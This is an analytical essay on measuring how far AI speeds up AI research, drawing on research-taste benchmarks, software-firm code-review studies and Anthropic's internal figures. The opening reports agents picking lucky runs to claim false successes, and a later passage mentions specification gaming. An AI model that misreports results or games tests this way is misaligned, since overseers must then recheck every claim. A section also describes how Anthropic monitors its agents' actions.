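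Reports of false successes create work for people, who have to find out which results are real. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a lab's tests pass every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. About two thirds of the apparent successes are then real. If researchers pick out lucky runs and the tests pass 30% of the bad ideas as a result, only about a quarter are real. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

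InnovationEval is a demanding test, but it does not show how the agents compare with a typical researcher. SDPO was successful enough to be published, and many capable researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match it. The test also covers only one technique, which is a very small sample. A lack of ideas does not fully explain the low score, since models with prior knowledge of the answer still fell short, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Fable 5.1's failure seems partly due to poor judgment, because an experienced researcher would suspect a bug before giving up on a published method that did not work.

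### Research with a fixed goal

Agents do much better when somebody else has set the goal and they can measure their progress towards it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

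The test shows that a model can repeatedly change code, time it and keep what helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would choose a worthwhile goal. Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was. There would be much less to gain from code that a lab's engineers had already optimised for years. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

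In another Anthropic project, agents had to come up with their own hypotheses about how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which could share findings with one another, closed 97%.

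The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, which is more than the code test required. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can do very well in a small test by exploiting something peculiar to that test, so a lab has to check for this before using the method in a large training run.

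This result contradicts InnovationEval less than it seems to, because the two tests held agents to very different human standards. Anthropic's agents competed with two people who had a week, while Epoch AI's competed with a published method and had to beat a strong baseline first. Agents of the same ability could therefore look superhuman in one test and hopeless in the other.

### Choosing the next step

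Most research decisions are smaller than inventing a method, such as choosing what to try next after an odd result. To test how well models make these decisions, Anthropic reviewed sessions in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

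Anthropic chose the moments in this test because the researcher had gone wrong, so a colleague of equal skill would probably also have made a better choice in many of them. The figures therefore do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

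How useful the suggestions are therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong, which neither sample measures. If they go wrong in a fifth of such moments, the two results imply that the model would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time. Researchers would have to go wrong in over two thirds of the moments for the model to have the better suggestion more than half the time. A model that has the better suggestion 29% of the time would still be valuable as a second opinion, as long as the user can recognise the better idea.

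The test also relies on a Claude model to judge suggestions that nobody carried out. The low score on the 127 good moments suggests the judge does not simply favour other Claude models, but it may still prefer a plausible plan that would have failed. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that runs the chosen experiments and measures the results. It has eight AI research problems, such as choosing training text for a small language model. The model or person under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each problem, and the best attempt set the human standard.

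The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. The quality of their final solutions has improved more slowly and has not accelerated, so recent models have mainly become quicker at finding good solutions.

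On problems with a clear score, choosing the next experiment no longer has to wait for people. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were weaker at interpreting results. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This resembles the failure in InnovationEval, where the agents did repeat their runs, but to find a lucky one.

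### When the score is missing

Researchers at a lab often have no reliable score to work from. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. The comparison is harsh on the models because the experts had worked with the score, and four problems are too few to make either drop statistically significant. Opus 5.0 usually looked for public data resembling what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

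In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks without a score. They gave the agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of tests on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their automatic reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

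Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI research will lead to explosive progress, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. Disagreement remained about the cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had committed to an early view and could not make use of criticism. The second problem might be easier to fix with better instructions and tools.

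Human judgment is also hard to assess. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussing the proposals in pairs, they agreed 68% of the time on comparisons they felt sure about. The paper's benchmark keeps 92 comparisons with especially clear preferences, on which researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and almost all other models did about as well as chance.

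Models are worse than experts at spotting the differences that experts agree on. But experts often disagree, so at least some of them must be making poor choices. An AI system could therefore improve a lab's decisions without matching the judgment of the lab's best researcher.

### Trial and error

Anthropic argues that a lab can progress quickly even if AI never acquires good research taste. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which AI already does well. Choosing directions is only a small part of the work, so people who did nothing else could each steer far more research than before.

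*TasteVal* partly supports this view. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' solutions, and none had a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned an existing method, and 8% changed one. At least in projects of this size, both people and AI succeeded without inventing new components.

Easy improvements run out. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by two METR researchers that compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks every apple within reach but leaves the higher ones on the tree. The researchers estimated in March 2026 that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice does not give two weeks' worth, because the second run finds much the same improvements.

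*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, which every run of both models cut from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable added new ideas to a stronger solution that the other two could not improve. A lab can therefore get more from trial and error with a better model, but running many copies of the same model is a poor substitute.

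Trial and error also needs chips. Anthropic says that progress depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets results, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. If so, somebody has to choose which ideas to test, and that choice matters more as AI produces more of them.

Suppose the true values of a lab's ideas follow a bell curve, and the lab tests the 20 ideas its researchers rate highest. Raising the correlation between ratings and true values from 0.2 to 0.6 improves the average chosen idea by about 0.3 standard deviations when there are 40 ideas to choose from, and by about 0.8 when there are 400. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) quotes a similar point from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who argued that without better selection of experiments, limited hardware and slow runs would soon bring sharply diminishing returns.

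Which view is right probably depends on how much compute an experiment takes. An agent speeding up a small training program can try hundreds of changes and keep those that shorten the running time, so taste hardly matters. A lab cannot work this way when it has enough compute for only a few experiments near the size of its largest model. Since some methods work only at that size, Anthropic's argument is weakest for the improvements that take the most compute to test.

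Good judgment about expensive experiments is also hard to train. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) points out that a lab may not learn whether an idea was good until long after somebody proposed it, and gets few such results to learn from. A training environment for debugging can score thousands of attempts in a day, but one for choosing research directions might need months per attempt. According to the essay, labs will probably gain more in the meantime by shortening researchers' feedback loops, with AI writing the code, watching the runs and pointing out anomalies. A researcher who sees a result the same day can still choose the next experiment personally, and gets more practice at choosing.

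### Better judgment in place of chips

If good judgment becomes easier to come by, it will relieve some of the shortage of compute. Suppose a cluster can run 20 experiments a week and one in ten leads to an improvement. The lab finds two improvements a week. If better choices raise the success rate to one in four, it finds five, as many as it would with 2.5 times the chips at the old success rate. Even perfect choices could raise the number only to 20, unless the ideas also got better or the experiments smaller.

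In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. Better judgment can therefore also save time when each experiment depends on the last, which extra chips often cannot do. Better judgment does not shorten the final training run, but it may reduce the number of attempts a lab needs to get that run right.

Part of this skill is predicting results, because a lab can skip an experiment whose outcome it already knows. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. That is much slower than the three-month doubling and suggests that labs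 will have to keep running most of their informative experiments for some years.

Models can also save chip time by thinking more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it wrote down predictions, decided in advance when it would stop a run, and read more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. Total costs rose by 53%. At their prices, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and replaced about $40 of chip time, so it cost more than it saved on a single chip. But thinking about an experiment costs about the same when the experiment uses a thousand chips, so a lab could save far more than it spends if the thinking helped as much there.

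Forecasts of runaway progress have relied on guesses about how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn instead put their measured rate into a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The share of simulations in which better taste alone made progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that taste improves as fast in large experiments on many chips as in small ones on a single chip, and that models improve at the same rate at choosing problems, which *TasteVal* does not test.

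They also added the measured rate to the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and the lab spends nothing on human researchers, the model predicts that algorithmic progress will sustain itself for most of the plausible range of one key parameter. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and if experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, it does not sustain itself anywhere in the range.

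## Code review in software firms

After an AI agent writes the code for an experiment, somebody usually has to check it before it goes into use. AI labs publish little about how long this takes, but ordinary software firms keep detailed records. An engineer who finishes a change opens a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review and approve the change. Many firms do this on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, which logs the time of every request, comment and approval. Economists can use these logs to see where work piles up when coding gets faster.

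### Slower reviews at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams through GitHub activity, tasks in the project tracker Jira, and calendar events. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), the November 2026 version of the study covers 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

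The firms adopted AI tools at different times, and Chen and Stratton used this to estimate the tools' effect. When one firm adopts coding agents in March and another in September, the second firm shows roughly how the first would have done from March to August without them. If pull requests rise by 40% at the first firm and by 5% at the second over those months, the estimated effect is 35 percentage points. This method, known as staggered difference-in-differences, gives misleading estimates if firms tend to adopt agents just as they speed up for some other reason, such as a product launch. Comparing whole firms has the advantage of including the burden on engineers who don't use agents but have to review what their colleagues' agents write.

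| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |

A Jira issue is a task such as a new feature or a bug fix, so resolved issues are the closest of these measures to finished work. Resolved issues rose a little over a third as much as pull requests did, and the increase was borderline significant. An earlier generation of AI coding assistants had practically no effect on resolved issues.

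Requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took nearly 60% longer. Because there were 36% more requests and each took 56% longer, the number awaiting approval at any moment more than doubled. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. Firms responded by moving staff time from writing code to reviewing it. Time spent writing fell by 22.7%, and time spent reviewing rose by 43.4%. Since the number of requests rose nearly as much, engineers spent only about 6% more time on each one. Most of the delay therefore probably came from waiting rather than from more careful reading.

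Almost four in five firms had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Adding reviewers is hard because a new reviewer first has to learn the code, and 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew it.

Review probably doesn't explain the whole gap between pull requests and finished tasks. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the study, pointed out that requirements, testing and coordination between teams can also delay delivery, and that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or cleaning up old code. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review only in the case of agents, so something else must have absorbed the gains from the earlier assistants. A firm could test how much review matters by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers and seeing whether they resolve more issues.

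Woodruff takes the gap as a sign that engineers submit more code of lower quality and reviewers catch the faults before they reach customers. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which fits this view, although the number of bug reports is a weak indicator of serious outages.

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If reviewing stays as fast as it is now, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4%. Both figures depend on assumptions about AI progress, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either one alone.

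### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that handled the extra code differently. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Engineers could use AI tools without spending limits. Of the 802 developers in the study, 564 were active in at least three months. Within this group, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

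AI accounts for only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used developers whose AI use did not change to estimate what would have happened anyway. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46 in total. That may be slightly too high, because developers who didn't use AI may have written less code while they reviewed everyone else's.

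The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra requests included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, although nobody measured how useful they were.

The company also had more active developers, so its total requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers.

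| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Because the total number of requests tripled, people still commented on about two thirds more requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

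Reverts, which are requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all requests. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of requests rose faster. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that counting reverts misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also warn that the company applied its "created by AI" label itself and may have used it more often for safe changes.

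### From code to releases

Both of those studies stop before the software reaches its users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to the release of new versions. Many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately, so the researchers matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could affect the results, so as a check they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

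The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The best-fitting elasticity of substitution is 0.25, so the two inputs are strong complements. If code and human effort had equal weights, the formula from the first section would give a maximum gain of 26% at a single stage, even with unlimited code.

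This estimate assumes that every release represents the same amount of output, but some releases contain far more changes than others. If AI speeds up a team's coding, the team may still release a new version every month and put more changes into each one. Counting releases would then overstate how much of a bottleneck people are.

Data on new apps avoid this problem. In three of the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, yet the total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The data don't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

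### Why the results can all be right

The three studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

| Developers studied | Change in pull requests | Change in later output |
|---|---|---|
| 655 firms | +36% | +14% resolved issues |
| One company with a target | +109%, of which AI explains perhaps 46% | Not measured |
| More than 100,000 on GitHub | +150% | +30% releases |

He and colleagues did not count releases, so the company that doubled its pull requests may have released only 30% more software. The cautious estimate of AI's effect at that company is also fairly close to the 36% at the 655 firms. The increase on GitHub was much larger, perhaps partly because some developers there work on their own public projects and don't need anyone's approval.

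The findings about review are also compatible, because firms with too many changes to review can respond in different ways. Suppose a team's reviewers have 60 hours a week and spend an hour on each change, and AI doubles the number of changes from 50 to 100 a week. The team can let the backlog grow by 40 changes a week, cut each review to 36 minutes, let an AI reviewer approve 40 changes a week by itself, or move 40 hours of engineers' time a week from coding to review. The 655 firms mostly accepted longer waits and moved engineers. The company with the target relied on AI reviewers and lighter human review. Even there, changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to being merged into the main code than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

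Neither approach led to a clear increase in faults. AI reviewers may catch as much as people do, or human reviewers may mostly catch problems that would never have led to a bug report or a revert. Bug reports and reverts may also be too crude as measures to show the damage. Which of these explanations is right matters to anyone who wants to speed up review by doing less of it.

### When freed time improves the remaining work

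Moving engineers from coding to review can also make the reviews better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this effect in *O-Ring Automation* by extending Kremer's O-ring model, in which output depends on the product of the qualities of all tasks. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

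Automating a task can be worthwhile even when the machine does it worse than the person, because the person then has more time for other tasks. Suppose an engineer designs, codes and reviews at a quality of 0.8 each, and overall quality is the product of the three, 0.51. If AI takes over the coding at a quality of 0.75 and the engineer uses the extra time to raise design and review to 0.9 each, overall quality rises to 0.61.

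A firm therefore can't decide which tasks to automate by looking at them one at a time. Once the engineer designs at 0.9, for example, AI has to be better than before to be worth using for design. In other cases, automation is worthwhile only if the firm automates several tasks together, because automating one frees too little time to make a difference. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They argue that measures of job exposure that simply add up automatable tasks therefore overstate how many workers AI will displace.

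But the benefit of extra time depends on how much there is to check. If an engineer who used to spend 10 hours a week reviewing 10 changes now has 20 hours for the same number, each change gets two hours instead of one. If AI has raised the number to 30, each gets only 40 minutes, and the reviews will probably get worse. At the 655 firms, reviewing time grew slightly faster than the number of requests. At the company with the target, requests per reviewer doubled, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

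### Handing over neighbouring steps together

A firm can also reduce checking by giving AI several steps in a row. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a person checks only the last result of such a chain. For example, a data scientist might let AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then read only the report. If the report is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, so a longer chain needs more attempts but fewer checks.

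The paper gives an example with three steps. In the table, the second column of times shows how long a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and the last column allows for repeated attempts.

| Step | Hours by hand | Hours per AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

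If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 hours. If AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, each attempt takes four hours of the person's time and succeeds 26% of the time, so the expected total is 15.6 hours. The firm should give AI the second step even though AI usually fails at it, because doing that step by hand would mean also doing or checking the time-consuming first step separately.

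The order of the work therefore matters. In another example from the paper, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If they alternate, AI isn't worth using and the job takes 28 hours. The job takes about 24 hours if the two suitable steps are adjacent, because AI can then do both with a single check. AI becomes worth using once its success rate on each suitable step exceeds about 61% when those steps are adjacent, compared with 75% when they alternate. A lab or firm may thus see no benefit from several model improvements and then change how it works after the next one.

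Demirer, Horton and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's models. Steps performed by AI tend to occur next to one another, and people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for neighbouring ones. People use AI for fewer steps in jobs where the steps suited to AI are more scattered.

The model assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and that the reviewer always notices a failure. Neither assumption is quite true of code. AI-written requests at He and colleagues' company were about 56% larger than others, and a reviewer who sees only the final result can miss a mistake made much earlier. In the three-step example, the chain remains better than handling the steps separately until each check takes about nine hours instead of four. The harm from an undetected mistake could far outweigh the time saved.

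### What carries over to an AI lab

Labs also review code before they use it, and Anthropic has reported that this review is a bottleneck too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers published code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was typically around eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone else fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Labs may treat internal training code more carefully, since a mistake in it can waste a lot of computing.

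AI labs probably also need reviewers who already know the code. The need may be greater there, because only a few people may understand a given part of the training system. The gains from AI may also depend on the age of the code, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. Adopting AI raised output there by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If so, AI should speed up work on new experiments more than work on the long-lived software that runs the cluster.

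Weak demand for new apps matters much less for AI labs. A lab that finds a faster way to train models can use it without waiting for customers to discover it. The lab can also often test the change by running it and measuring the result, which is harder for a feature meant to please users.

Bug reports and reverts are even less useful as signs of quality at a lab than at a software firm. Users complain when an app crashes, but an error in an experiment may only make a bad idea score slightly better than it should. Nobody reports the error, and researchers may base their next ten experiments on the result. A lab can safely review throwaway experimental code lightly only if somebody checks the results carefully.

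The largest difference is that a software firm needs few resources to put an approved change into use, while a lab often needs scarce chips to find out whether the change helps. If the cluster is already full, faster code review only moves the queue from the reviewers to the cluster. Repeated attempts also use more computing in a lab. The three-step chain above saves about 20 hours of human work but needs nearly four attempts on average. That is a good trade if each attempt uses a few dollars of computing, but a terrible one if each occupies a thousand chips for a day. Labs should therefore use long chains mainly for small experiments, and check the work before any run that needs a lot of compute.

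The same shortage makes Gans and Goldfarb's argument more relevant to large experiments than to ordinary software. AI can triple the number of code changes, but a lab needs more chips or more efficient methods to triple its large training runs. While those runs are limited, researchers who no longer write code would have more time to design each one and interpret its result.

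## Anthropic's figures on faster researchers

Anthropic has published figures for several of the steps between writing code and improving a model, but each measures something different.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4x | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their own output with AI, compared with having no AI |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
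| April to June 2026 | 8x | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |
| August 2026 | Under 2x | Anthropic's view of how much faster AI makes its research |
| July to September 2026 | Over 45x | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote |

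The first three figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June. The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's view of its research speed. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) takes the last two figures from a securities filing.

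Over the summer, engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024, but Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. Outside evaluators were less sure that the speedup was below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

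Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits until Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders had already given a figure of 90% or more that included them, so the rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a different way of counting.

### Review and unused ideas

As engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, which Anthropic described as a sign of Amdahl's law. If an engineer spent three hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much with the same care would take 24 hours a week, and reading 45 times as much would take 135. Anthropic's staff must therefore read each line faster or leave much of the reading to AI.

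An automated reviewer based on Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can be merged into the codebase. Anthropic estimated from old changes that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The company's checks at the time had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them would be an improvement.

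The estimate is less informative about the code Anthropic merges today. Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so they provide little evidence of whether Claude notices its own. Anthropic also did not report how often the reviewer flags correct code. If the reviewer raised nine false alarms for every real bug, engineers would have to read ten warnings to find one bug. The estimate also leaves out errors in experiments, which don't cause incidents on a website.

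People check an even smaller share of what AI agents do on Anthropic's systems. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. One monitor screens every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to a person. Spending ten minutes on each of the 100,000 would require more than 400 full-time staff. Automated monitoring prevents that bottleneck, but it only works if the 50 transcripts it selects are the ones that most need human review.

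Anthropic also had more ideas, tools and simulations than it could pursue, so producing them even faster would have added little.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic based the 26% on about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's proposed scale. "Leading" is one level below full autonomy, and IT之家 describes it as AI doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

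The 26% is a share of work, not a speed-up. If that work also took 26% of researchers' time, and having Claude lead it cut the human time to zero, researchers would get everything done 1.35 times as fast. To become four times as fast, they would also have to do the other 74% about three times as fast with Claude's help. The published figures do not show whether they do.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. The rise since then is more convincing than the level, because a Claude model that overrates Claude's part would probably have done so in both months. But the scale has only a few levels, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborating" to "leading" at about the same time. The rise therefore does not mean that Claude became more than 26 times as helpful.

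### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's poll asked staff to think only of projects they would have worked on anyway, which was meant to exclude work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. Respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and developers have overestimated AI's help before.

The clearest case is a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of roughly 40 percentage points.

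METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). AI had probably become more useful, but METR considers these results unreliable. They most likely understate the time saved, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

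Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, making the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial finds no gain. Anthropic's staff also had much better models in 2026, so these trials can't show how much AI helped them. The trials are better evidence that people have trouble estimating how much AI speeds them up than of how much to subtract from their estimates.

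People can also judge their speed correctly and still overestimate the value of what they produce. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. If Anthropic's fourfold gain overstated value by the same ratio, the gain in value would be between 1.9 and 2.7 times. This adjustment is rough and may be too large, because Anthropic tried to exclude such extra work when it worded its question.

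METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, and they may have overcorrected for it. METR (2026) also estimated from the transcripts of seven of its technical staff that they did the tasks they gave to Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast. These figures are closer to an upper limit on their overall gain, because they cover only the work the staff chose to do with AI.

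METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The March poll was at least larger, with 130 respondents, compared with fewer than 20 in each of the surveys Anthropic ran for two previous models.

### Why line counts overstate output

Counting lines of code doesn't depend on people's memory, but it is a poor measure of effort and a worse measure of value. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise is almost certainly larger than the true gain in productivity. It also says that it does not reward people for writing more lines.

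In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody was going to spend four years on them, so Anthropic did not gain four years of work on its priorities. When AI makes code easier to write, people also write code they would not otherwise have thought worth writing. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this as the reason engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code.

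AI can also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. That range comes from only ten developers, who used much older models.

### From more code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure in July to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. Suppose researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, and AI makes coding $g$ times as fast but nothing else. If they then divide their time in the best way, their uplift $U$ and the multiple of code they write, $M$, are

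$$U=\left[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}},\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

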